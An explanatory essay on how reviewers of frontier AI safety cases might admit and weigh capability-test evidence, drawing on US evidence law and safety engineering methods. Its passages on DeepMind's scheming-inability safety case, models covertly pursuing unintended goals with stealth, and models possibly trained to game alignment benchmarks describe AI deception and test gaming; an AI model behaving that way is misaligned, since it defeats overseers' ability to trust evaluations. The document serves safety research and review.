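# Admissibility and evidential weight in frontier AI safety cases

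## Safety cases and the two questions asked of a test result

A safety case is a document in which the developer or operator of a system argues, step by step and from evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use. In several industries, including nuclear power and railways, a regulator must approve a safety case before an operator can build or run a system. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI developers have been adapting the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

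Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests of whether the model can do a dangerous task. These tests vary widely in quality, so a reviewer needs a policy for the poor ones. In a two-step review, the reviewer first decides which results may count at all and then how much weight to give each of those, which is roughly how courts treat evidence. In a one-step review, the reviewer excludes nothing and gives poor results little or no weight. To compare the two, it helps to know what a safety case contains and what a test result measures.

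### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to AI and divided a safety case into four parts. The scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds, such as who will have access to the model. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments break the objectives into smaller claims, and the evidence supports those claims. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Good test scores are therefore not enough unless the developer explains why they show that the objectives have been met. The reviewer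 then has to judge how relevant and how strong the scores are, preferably after reproducing a few of them.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example for hacking. The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer splits this into claims about particular attackers, methods and targets, for instance that the model cannot help a non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer substitutes the testable claim that the model scores below a set level on a collection of hacking puzzles. This substitution only works if the puzzles fairly represent real hacking, and the developer must state and support that assumption as a separate claim. A specific reason to doubt any part of this argument, such as that the developer picked puzzles it knew the model was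 bad at, is called a defeater.

Feakins and colleagues find a gap in this template, where a claim about novel kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence with no argument connecting the two. Their criticism seems fair. The evidence consists of monitoring and of protocols for revising the case and responding to emergencies. It might show that the developer would notice a new kind of attack, but that would not be enough to show that the risk is acceptable.

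Without the connecting argument, a reviewer cannot tell whether a result bears on the claim. Feakins and colleagues also object that AI developers rely too heavily on tests just before release. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that testing is one step among many.

Practice still lags behind theory. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The same month, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra complained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

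### Inability arguments

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer argues that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. A control argument relies on restrictions placed around the system, a trustworthiness argument on the system's consistently good behaviour, and a deference argument on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

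An inability argument starts with a red team, a group whose job is to think like attackers. The team lists ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restrained them. It then designs proxy tasks that a model must be able to do to carry out those attacks. The developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on examples of the tasks, tests it, and finds that it still fails. The developer must still defend several claims, including that fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities, that the model will stay incapable while it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues expected the last claim to be hard to defend, because a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps.

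The argument depends on a model's failure at a task, and models fail for many reasons. The model may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. A reassuring result is one that a developer offers as evidence of safety, and the standard example is a failure at a dangerous task. Success at the same task is an adverse result, which counts against safety.

Inability arguments about hacking are ceasing to work for the strongest models, as Buhl and colleagues expected would happen eventually. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt,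 so a developer with a weaker model could still try to argue that its model can't carry out this kind of attack.

### What goes into a test result

A test result depends on the model version, the tools it had, the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. For example, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI gave Anthropic's model access to a simulated company network and told it to attack. The task had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The model got ten attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). It finished the task three times and completed 22 steps on average.

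Each of those choices affects the result. The model achieved 30% when scored by complete takeovers and 69% when scored by steps. Its performance was still improving as it approached the token limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised both figures. Tools also affect scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison of three scaffolds across five models, addresses the problem that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold allows.

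The version tested also matters. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete a second AISI network called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model, then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Anyone who had read the April failure as inability and applied it to every version of Mythos Preview would have been wrong by May.

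A reviewer can make these allowances only if the tester reports the details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires testers to report the number of test items, the format of the answers and any scoring details that another team would need to replicate the test. If people graded the answers, it also requires the number of graders.

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time. Testers often do too little of it, and may then record a failure where a determined attacker would have succeeded.

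Test-deployment mismatch is any difference between the tested system or conditions and those in real use. For example, AISI's April test networks had no active defenders, which made them easier targets than many real networks.

Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions, answers or scoring methods before or during the test. It can make a score misleading in ways that are hard for outsiders to detect. Cotra raises a related worry that training may simply have taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

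### Admissibility, weight and sufficiency

A test result is admissible if a reviewer may use it as evidence for or against a given claim. Evidential weight is how much an admitted result should change belief in that claim. Sufficiency, judged at the end of the review, is whether all the admitted evidence together is enough for the decision.

An admission test is a set of conditions, stated in advance, that a result must meet before a reviewer admits it. Suppose the conditions are that the result comes from the version under review and that the tester has described the test well enough for others to check it. Suppose also that the claim is that the April version of Mythos Preview cannot attack industrial equipment, and that AISI's records of the Cooling Tower failure meet both conditions. The reviewer admits the failure but gives it very little weight, because the model got stuck on ordinary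 IT and the failure is almost no evidence about its skill with industrial systems. A developer's bare statement that its model failed five hundred realistic attacks on industrial equipment would carry a good deal of weight if it were accurate, but it fails the admission test because nobody can check it.

The answers to both questions depend on the claim the test result is used to support. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The evidence included tests of stealth. The reviewers thought these tests moderately supported the claim that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment,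 which is the claim a decision-maker cares about.

Evidence can be admissible and carry real weight but still be insufficient. Barrett and colleagues argue that where the stakes are high, behavioural tests alone cannot provide enough assurance about a system whose workings nobody can inspect. It is hard to see how any number of tests in which a model fails at hacking could establish a risk below one in ten million per year. Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical thresholds in their template for a similar reason. They thought a number would suggest a rigour the field did not have.

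### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the weight of a single test result. It is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is not. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely either way, so it should not change anyone's mind. A result is reassuring if the ratio is below 1 and adverse if it is above 1.

Suppose a test consists of ten attempts at an attack, and the model fails the test only if all ten attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 15% of attempts will fail the test about 20% of the time (0.85 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.197). A model that cannot do the attack should always fail the test, but if scoring faults and unintended shortcuts let it pass 5% of the time, it will fail 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 0.20 divided by 0.95, or 0.21.

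An example with 200 models, half of them capable of the attack, shows how a ratio of 0.21 should change a reviewer's belief. Twenty of the capable models fail the test, as do 95 of the others, so 20 of the 115 failures, or 17%, come from capable models. A reviewer who thought there was a 50% chance that a model was capable of the attack should therefore lower that estimate to 17% after seeing the model fail. In general, the reviewer multiplies the prior odds by the ratio. A reviewer who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would end up at a little over 2%.

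A success on the same test has a ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, which would raise the first reviewer's probability from 50% to 94%. A success on this test shifts belief more than a failure does, because a capable model is more likely to fail by bad luck than an incapable one is to succeed by good luck.

If the tester had cut the token budget so far that even a capable model would fail 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a failure would rise to 0.84, and the reviewer's probability that the model is capable would fall only from 50% to 46%. The developer could report that "the model failed" in either case.

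The weak point is the source of the inputs. Sometimes a tester can estimate the 20% by running the test on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and counting its failures. Often the figure is a matter of judgement. Barrett and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in their review but published verbal grades instead of ratios, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two members who did the work valued the exercise because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful. This is a reason to distrust a ratio quoted to two decimal places, though a reviewer still has to judge roughly how often a capable model would fail the test.

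### A fictional case

A developer wants to release a new version of its model. In its safety case, it claims that the model cannot break into a company's network and take control of it without a person steering the model past obstacles. As evidence, the developer offers the results of six tests, all of which the model failed.

One result comes from a well-run test of the version the developer intends to release. The testers built a realistic network, gave the model good tools and a generous token budget, let it try many times, and kept full logs.

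The other five results come from weak tests of an earlier version. The tests all used short hacking puzzles, the same basic scaffold and a small budget, with only a couple of attempts at each puzzle. The developer lists the results as five separate pieces of evidence, although the tests were much alike.

Then a security researcher with no connection to the developer claims, in a one-page report to the reviewer, that the model broke into and took over a test network modeled on a company's. The researcher does not give the model version, attaches no logs, and leaves unclear how much help the model had.

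## How courts separate admitting evidence from weighing it

If the developer's six tests and the researcher's one-page report were offered as evidence in a US federal trial, a judge would decide which of them the jury could hear about, and the jury would decide how much to believe each one. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975, govern the judge's decision in some detail but contain almost nothing about the jury's.

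### From relevance to admission

The judge first decides whether the evidence is relevant. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Almost any likelihood ratio other than 1 meets this standard. The developer's five puzzle tests would probably count as relevant, since a model able to take over a company's network is at least a little less likely than other models to fail short hacking puzzles.

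Relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule keeps it out. Rule 403, the broadest exception, lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, of confusing or misleading the jury, of wasting time or of needless repetition substantially outweighs the evidence's probative value. A judge might use the last ground to admit only one or two of the puzzle tests.

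Probative value is roughly the same as weight, so a judge who applies Rule 403 already estimates weight when deciding whether to admit evidence. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with possessing a gun after a felony conviction. He offered to admit the conviction, which would have kept the jury from learning that it was for a violent assault. The prosecutors refused, and the trial judge let them name the offence. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a mistake, because the name of the offence proved hardly anything that the admission did not, and it might have led jurors to convict Old Chief for being a violent man. The judge should have compared the name of the offence with the admission, which requires a fairly careful estimate of what each would add.

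In close cases the default matters more than the judge's estimate. Because the danger must *substantially* outweigh the probative value to justify exclusion, a judge who finds the two about equal admits the evidence and leaves the finer judgement to the jury. Rule makers can also reverse the default. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) recommends a change to Rule 609, which covers the use of a defendant's past convictions to discredit his testimony. A judge would admit a conviction that did not involve dishonesty only if its probative value substantially outweighed the prejudice. The committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules, wanted a higher bar because many courts had been admitting inflammatory convictions, which can deter defendants from testifying.

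Rulings often depend on disputed facts, and Rule 104 contains two standards for settling them. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether a witness is qualified and whether evidence meets the conditions for admission. The Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the judge must find the necessary facts more likely than not (a preponderance of the evidence). Rule 104(b) applies when a piece of evidence matters only if some other fact is true. For example, a statement offered to show what someone believed is relevant only if that person heard it. The judge then needs to find only that a reasonable jury could accept that fact. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), prosecutors accused a man of selling stolen videotapes and wanted to show that he had also sold stolen televisions. The judge could admit that evidence if jurors could reasonably infer that the televisions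 were stolen, for instance from their very low price, even if the judge was not convinced.

Suppose a judge thinks a fact is 40% likely to be true, but can see how reasonable people might put it above 50%. Rule 104(a) would keep out evidence that depends on this fact, while Rule 104(b) would let it in. Much of the recent trouble over expert evidence came from courts that applied the lenient 104(b) standard where the rules called for the stricter 104(a) one. Furman's committee now wants to write the preponderance ("more likely than not") standard into the text of Rule 104(a). It also wants to drop the idea of "conditional" relevance from Rule 104(b), because all relevance depends on some condition. The public has until 15 February 2027 to comment, according to U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026).

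A judge may also admit evidence for one purpose only. For example, a judge may admit customers' letters complaining about a car's brakes to show that the manufacturer knew of a possible fault, but not to prove that the brakes were faulty. If a party asks, the judge must under Rule 105 restrict such evidence to its proper use and instruct the jury accordingly. It is doubtful that people follow such instructions well, and experiments suggest that even judges have trouble ignoring evidence they have excluded.

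### Daubert, Joiner and Kumho Tire

Experts can give opinions about events they did not witness, using methods that jurors may not understand, so expert testimony must pass an extra test under Rule 702. Three Supreme Court decisions shaped that test.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that an anti-nausea drug had caused their children's birth defects. Published studies of human patients had not found this effect. The families' experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data. The lower courts rejected this evidence because scientists did not generally accept such methods as proof of the claim. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the old test of general acceptance, and that a judge must instead decide whether the expert's reasoning is scientifically valid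 and fits the facts in dispute. The Court suggested that judges consider whether the theory has been tested and peer reviewed, the technique's error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field accepts it. The Court added that even after admitting evidence, a judge can take the case away from the jury in a later ruling that the evidence is not sufficient to support a verdict.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed his exposure to PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. His experts cited studies in which infant mice developed cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. The mice had a different kind of cancer, and the electrician was an adult whose exposure had been far smaller. The trial judge excluded the experts' opinions, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling. It held that appeal courts may overturn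 a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude expert evidence only for an abuse of discretion, and that a judge may reject an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. In *Daubert*, the Court had told judges to assess experts' methods and not their conclusions. *Joiner* made that distinction much less clear.

Justice Stevens dissented in part. The majority had examined the studies separately and found each one inadequate. The electrician's experts had based their view on all the studies together, and Stevens saw nothing unscientific in that. His objection applies to any review that rules on evidence item by item, because several results that are weak alone may be fairly strong together.

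*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who are not scientists. After a tyre blowout on a minivan killed a passenger, an engineer was ready to testify that the tyre was defective. He had examined it by sight and touch, and his own rule was that if a tyre lacked at least two of four signs of misuse, a defect must have caused the failure. The tyre was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures. The Court agreed with the trial judge that his method was not reliable enough for this tyre. It added that judges need not apply the *Daubert* questions as a checklist, since different kinds of expertise need different checks.

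### The 2023 amendment to Rule 702

In 2000 the rule makers wrote these ideas into Rule 702. Expert testimony had to rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, and the expert had to have applied those methods reliably to the case. But many courts kept treating insufficient facts or a badly applied method as something for the jury to weigh.

Capra (2024), in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, explains how this could happen. Daniel Capra has been the evidence committee's reporter since 1996 and drafts its proposals. In his view, *Daubert* contained language that supported both admitting and excluding experts. Judges who preferred to admit them quoted its remark that the remedy for "shaky but admissible" evidence is cross-examination, while those who preferred to exclude them relied on its reference to Rule 104(a), which implies the preponderance standard. But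 the text of Rule 104(a) did not mention any standard of proof, so a judge had to follow a footnote in *Daubert* back to *Bourjaily*, or notice a brief remark in the committee's long note on the 2000 amendment, to find one.

The committee started with a different problem. In 2016 Eric Lander, who co-chaired a presidential advisory project on forensic science, called Capra to ask whether the committee could write standards for forensic testimony. Lander's group had found that some forensic methods had little empirical support, and participants at a symposium the next year added that experts routinely overstated their conclusions. Capra drafted a special rule for forensic experts that would have required empirical studies showing that a method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate under conditions appropriate to its intended use. The committee rejected the draft because it overlapped with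 Rule 702, nobody could say exactly what counted as "forensic", and members saw no good reason to single out one kind of expert.

Capra then proposed to ban overstatement by any expert. He had found it in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases on forensic experts. The Department of Justice opposed the ban, and other members feared endless arguments about wording, such as whether an expert who said that a driver "definitely" caused an accident would be overstating. The compromise was a small change to Rule 702(d), which now requires that the expert's *opinion* reflect a reliable application of the methods to the facts, so an opinion that goes further than its method allows is inadmissible.

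Capra told the committee about a law review article by David Bernstein and Eric Lasker showing how often courts had treated conditions for admission as questions of weight. The committee hesitated to amend a rule just to restate what it already meant, but it eventually added the standard of proof to the text. Since December 2023, the rule has required the party offering an expert to show the court that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets each condition. The committee's note describes the contrary rulings as "an incorrect application of Rules 702 and 104(a)". It does not name the courts, partly because a judge who wrote that a flaw went to weight might have first found the basis for the testimony sufficient.

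The amendment still leaves questions of weight to the jury. Once the judge has found an expert's basis sufficient, the other side can argue to the jury that the basis could have been better. The committee's example is an expert who has not read every study on a subject. The jury may give the opinion less weight for that reason, but the judge need not exclude it.

### How appeal courts have applied it

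In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), the full Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ordered a new trial on damages because EcoFactor's damages expert lacked sufficient facts for his opinion. A jury had awarded EcoFactor about $20 million for infringement of a smart thermostat patent. The expert had testified that three earlier licensees agreed to pay a particular rate per unit. The court found that the licences did not support this, because they recorded EcoFactor's own belief about the rate and the licensees had paid lump sums. Two of the ten judges dissented in part. One of them, Judge Stark, thought that there was enough evidence for the expert's reading and that the dispute was for the jury to resolve.

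In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), an expert attributed a man's blood cancer to the weedkiller Roundup by listing possible causes and ruling out the others. The trial judge excluded the opinion because the expert had no reliable basis for ruling out obesity. The Ninth Circuit agreed, and held that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favour of admission.

Courts have not been entirely consistent. In *Rodríguez v. Hospital San Cristobal* (2024), the First Circuit repeated its older formula that a weak factual basis affects the weight of an expert's opinion. *EcoFactor* suggests that clearer wording cannot remove every dispute. Deciding whether an expert had enough facts is sometimes hard to distinguish from deciding whether the expert was right about them, and a judge who goes too far in deciding who is right is doing the jury's job.

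### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it leaves a gap when someone offers an AI system's output without an expert to vouch for it. Furman gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a person who only pressed the button. In a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin imagines a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

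In response, the committee proposed a new Rule 707, unrelated to Capra's forensic draft of the same number. The version published in August 2025 would have required "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet the conditions of Rule 702 if a human witness giving the same opinion would have had to meet them. It exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee had voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

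The comments were mixed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others saw no problem yet. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness at a January 2026 hearing quoted a commentary that called attempts to offer AI output without an expert improbable and risky for the party making them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's goals but feared that its text would encourage unreliable evidence. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters also disagreed about whether good validation tests could be enough for a court to admit AI output without an expert to explain it.

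The committee redrafted the rule in response. The new version covers the products of "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft note lists matters for the judge to consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in conditions similar enough to those of the case, whether the output is reproducible, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, but might admit it if validation studies show a low error rate. Designers of an admission test for AI safety evidence could reuse much of this list.

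On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft. It wanted technical experts to examine the redraft in the autumn and help decide whether any rule was necessary. In June the parent committee approved the changes to Rule 104 for public comment, while Rule 707 remained only under "continued consideration", according to U.S. Courts (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was by then more than three years from taking effect.

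The committee scheduled the experts' symposium for its October meeting in Boston. The draft's prospects look poor. In an abstract the blog posted on the day of that meeting, Bellin writes that the federal proposal did not survive public comment. He proposes treating AI statements as hearsay instead, so a witness could not normally repeat what a chatbot had told them. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The committee next meets on 14 April 2027, according to U.S. Courts' *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees*.

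### Why the law has two steps

The usual explanation for having judges screen expert evidence is that juries weigh it. The committee note to the 2023 amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 justifies the judge's role on the ground that jurors may lack the knowledge to assess an expert's methods or to notice when a conclusion goes beyond them. Juries also give no reasons for their verdicts, and the rules largely bar jurors from testifying about their deliberations. An appeal court will therefore probably never find out if jurors gave a worthless test great weight, but it can review the judge's decision to admit the test.

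Courts also screen experts before trial to save time and money. Each admitted expert may need a day of testimony, an opposing expert and another day of cross-examination. Excluding an expert avoids all of that and may end the case, because a plaintiff who cannot prove causation without an expert has no claim for a jury to decide.

Exclusion also affects what evidence the parties bring. Dale Nance argued in *The Best Evidence Principle* (1988) that many exclusionary rules make sense as pressure on parties to produce the best evidence reasonably available. If a court refuses to hear a second-hand account, the party has a reason to find the person who saw the event. This argument would apply even if jurors weighed everything perfectly. But it assumes that better evidence exists and that the party can get it; otherwise, exclusion only deprives the court of information.

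### Free proof

In his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), Jeremy Bentham argued that English courts excluded far too much evidence. He attacked rules that barred whole classes of witnesses, including people with a financial interest in the case, because a judge could allow for a witness's interest but could learn nothing from a witness who was never heard. Bentham would still have excluded irrelevant evidence, and evidence whose expense, delay or vexation outweighed its value. His approach is close to Rule 403 without the concern for prejudice.

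Continental Europe reached free proof differently, by abandoning rules about weight. Its older courts normally needed two eyewitnesses or a confession to convict someone of a serious crime. Circumstantial evidence could not make up for a missing witness or confession, so courts used torture to get confessions. France replaced this system after the Revolution with the fact-finder's "intimate conviction", and German criminal courts now evaluate evidence freely. This freedom applies mainly to weight, and German law still excludes statements obtained by forbidden methods of interrogation. German judges must also explain their assessment in writing, and a higher court can overturn a judgment whose reasoning has gaps or contradictions.

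English-speaking courts also rely less on excluding evidence when there is no jury. In *Gulf States Utilities v. Ecodyne* (1981), a US appeal court called it useless for a judge sitting alone to exclude evidence as unfairly prejudicial, because the judge has to look at the evidence to exclude it. In *United States v. Brown* (2005), the Eleventh Circuit saw less need to screen expert evidence strictly when "the gatekeeper is keeping the gate only for himself". The conditions of Rule 702 still apply in such trials, but judges often admit the evidence provisionally and decide later how much weight to give it.

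US agencies are a closer comparison for safety review, because specialists decide many of their cases. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency holding a formal hearing may receive any oral or documentary evidence, though it should exclude what is irrelevant or unduly repetitious. In England, the Civil Evidence Act 1995 stopped civil courts from excluding evidence merely because it was hearsay. Hearsay now gets a one-step review, in which judges weigh it using factors listed in the Act, such as whether the party could reasonably have called the original witness and whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent the facts. This keeps some of the incentive Nance described, because a party that could have called the witness but did not can expect the judge to discount the evidence.

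### What carries over to safety cases

The burden of proof carries over easily to safety cases, since courts place it on the party that offers an expert and safety reviewers already place it on the developer. The ban on opinions that go beyond what their methods support is just as useful. If a developer argues that a model can't take over a company's network because it fails short puzzles, the argument has an analytical gap much like the one between the mouse studies and the electrician's cancer. Limited admission is also useful, since a test of an earlier version of a model may be good evidence about that version but poor evidence about the one under review.

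Protecting lay jurors is a much weaker reason for separating admissibility from weight in AI safety cases. A specialist reviewing test results has to read those from a poor test before excluding them, and is then in the same position as the judge in *Brown*. The reason may matter more if the specialist is preparing a summary for the executives or ministers who will make the decision, since they may be no better than jurors at spotting a test that gave the model too few attempts.

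The lack of an opposing party is a more serious difference. Under *Daubert*, courts can admit shaky evidence because an opponent can cross-examine the expert and present contrary evidence. Even after the 2023 amendment, a judge does not have to rule on reliability if nobody objects. A safety reviewer who copied this procedure without appointing someone to object might admit almost everything by default. The committee's reserve draft on deepfakes suggests a way to handle objections. A party that called a recording fake would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. Only then would the other side have to prove that the recording was more likely than not authentic. A safety reviewer could treat defeaters similarly, though an outsider without access to the model may be unable to meet even the initial burden.

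Excluding poorly documented evidence creates different incentives in a safety case than in a trial. In a trial, each side normally offers evidence that helps it, so exclusion hurts the side that did the careless work. An AI developer holds both its reassuring and its adverse results. If a reviewer excluded every poorly documented result, the developer would have a reason to document reassuring results well and adverse ones badly. A rule that improves evidence in court could therefore make it worse in a safety case, unless the reviewer treats missing records of an adverse result as a reason to investigate.

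Excluding evidence can do less harm in a safety review than in court, because the reviewer can often order another test. A court is usually trying to establish past events, and a lost document or a dead witness may be irreplaceable. In a safety review, the developer still has the model and can rerun it with better tools and full logs, if the release date leaves time.

Finally, AI developers often judge their own tests, whereas a judge rules on a litigant's expert. Separating admission from weighing does little about this if the same employees do both. The German requirement of written reasons may help more, because outsiders who can read why the developer admitted a result, and how much weight the result received, can dispute those specific decisions.

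## How safety engineers judge the evidence in a safety case

The developer of a safety case usually cites whatever evidence it thinks relevant, and an assessor reads all of it. No judge rules on the evidence before it is weighed. But some engineers have tried to separate doubts about the evidence from the argument that rests on it, and parts of their methods resemble a test of admissibility.

### A separate argument for confidence

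*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) blamed the length and confusion of many safety cases on a loose standard for what to include. Safety case writers put in anything with "any possible bearing on the safety of the system", which is close to the standard of relevance in US courts. They had nothing like Rule 403 to filter the material further, so it piled up "just in case", and reviewers struggled to find the weak points.

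Their remedy was to write two arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards, and everything in it must help explain how the developer controls a hazard. The confidence argument gives reasons to believe each step of the safety argument. For an insulin pump, the safety argument might include the claim that the design keeps the risk of an overdose low. The confidence argument would cover whether the design document describes the pump accurately, and even whether a word processor could have corrupted the file.

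The author of a safety case must argue that each piece of evidence it cites is both trustworthy and appropriate. Evidence is trustworthy if it is free from flaws, for example because the testers followed their procedure and tested the right version. It is appropriate if that kind of evidence can support the claim. Full logs might show that the fictional developer's five puzzle tests were trustworthy, but short puzzles would still be a poor way to find out whether a model can take over a company's network. Hawkins and colleagues thought trustworthiness was generally easier to argue, and wanted authors to address both explicitly.

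Evidence can be admitted with flaws on either count. Hawkins and colleagues call any gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence an assurance deficit, and they accept that some deficits will remain. The safety case's author has to list them and argue that they are tolerable, because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist or because the rest of the case doesn't depend much on the point. For example, a possible error in the pump's design document matters less if engineers will also test the finished pump. A reviewer who rules on each item in isolation can't judge whether the rest of the case makes a deficit tolerable, and would also miss deficits that several results share, like the basic scaffold and small budget in all five puzzle tests.

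The method excludes material meant to raise confidence in general if the author cannot connect it to a particular step. It would probably exclude a developer's account of how seriously its staff take safety, unless the account explained, for example, why a reviewer should trust the test logs.

### Assurance 2.0 step by step

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter method of the same name. The reasoning in a safety case should be deductive wherever possible under this method, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger claim must be true. Much of the remaining uncertainty is then about how well the evidence supports the smallest claims.

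Evidence enters the argument in two stages. The first produces a claim about what someone measured, such as "the model failed all forty puzzles". Testers bundle the result with its provenance, including the test set, how they judged outcomes and the software version. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) suggests sealing the bundle with a cryptographic checksum to protect its integrity. The second stage replaces the measured claim with a useful one, such as "the model cannot take over a company's network", and the safety case's author has to justify the replacement.

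*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses a story from the Second World War to show how people can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence. The US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the count covered only planes that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so Abraham Wald advised putting armour where the returning planes had no holes.

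Next, assessors consider how strongly the evidence confirms the useful claim. Confidence in the claim is not enough, because they may have been just as confident before they saw the evidence. For a claim C and evidence E, a measure due to John Maynard Keynes compares the probability of the claim before and after:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Another measure, which goes back to the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the likelihood ratio, turned upside down when C is a claim of safety:

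Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

In the test of ten attempts, a failure raised the probability that a model was incapable from 50% to 83%. Using base-10 logarithms, that failure scores 0.22 on Keynes's measure and 0.68 on Good's.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an expert whose confidence in a claim rises from 50% to 90%, for a Keynes score of 0.26, and call this "rather lukewarm". That description is odd because a claim that starts at 50% can never score above 0.30, even if the evidence proves it. No claim that starts above 40% could reach a pass mark of 0.4. Good's measure has no such ceiling. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using several measures and are content for assessors to apply the ideas informally, which seems wise because the scales behave so differently.

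Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of old evidence bears directly on the developer's five puzzle tests. In their example, engineers need to show that a test oracle, the means of deciding whether software has passed each test, is sound. They have checked it thoroughly, but against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed even slightly since then, the check provides no evidence of how the oracle handles the changed ones. Without further information, Bloomfield and Rushby give the check a weight of zero. They base that weight on the particular change, and an assessor who learned more about the oracle could revise it. A rule against evidence from earlier versions would have led to the same result here with less work, but would not have allowed that revision.

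If the strength of the evidence crosses a threshold, assessors accept the useful claim as a premise. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to frontier AI, describes this step as proceeding as if the premise were true.

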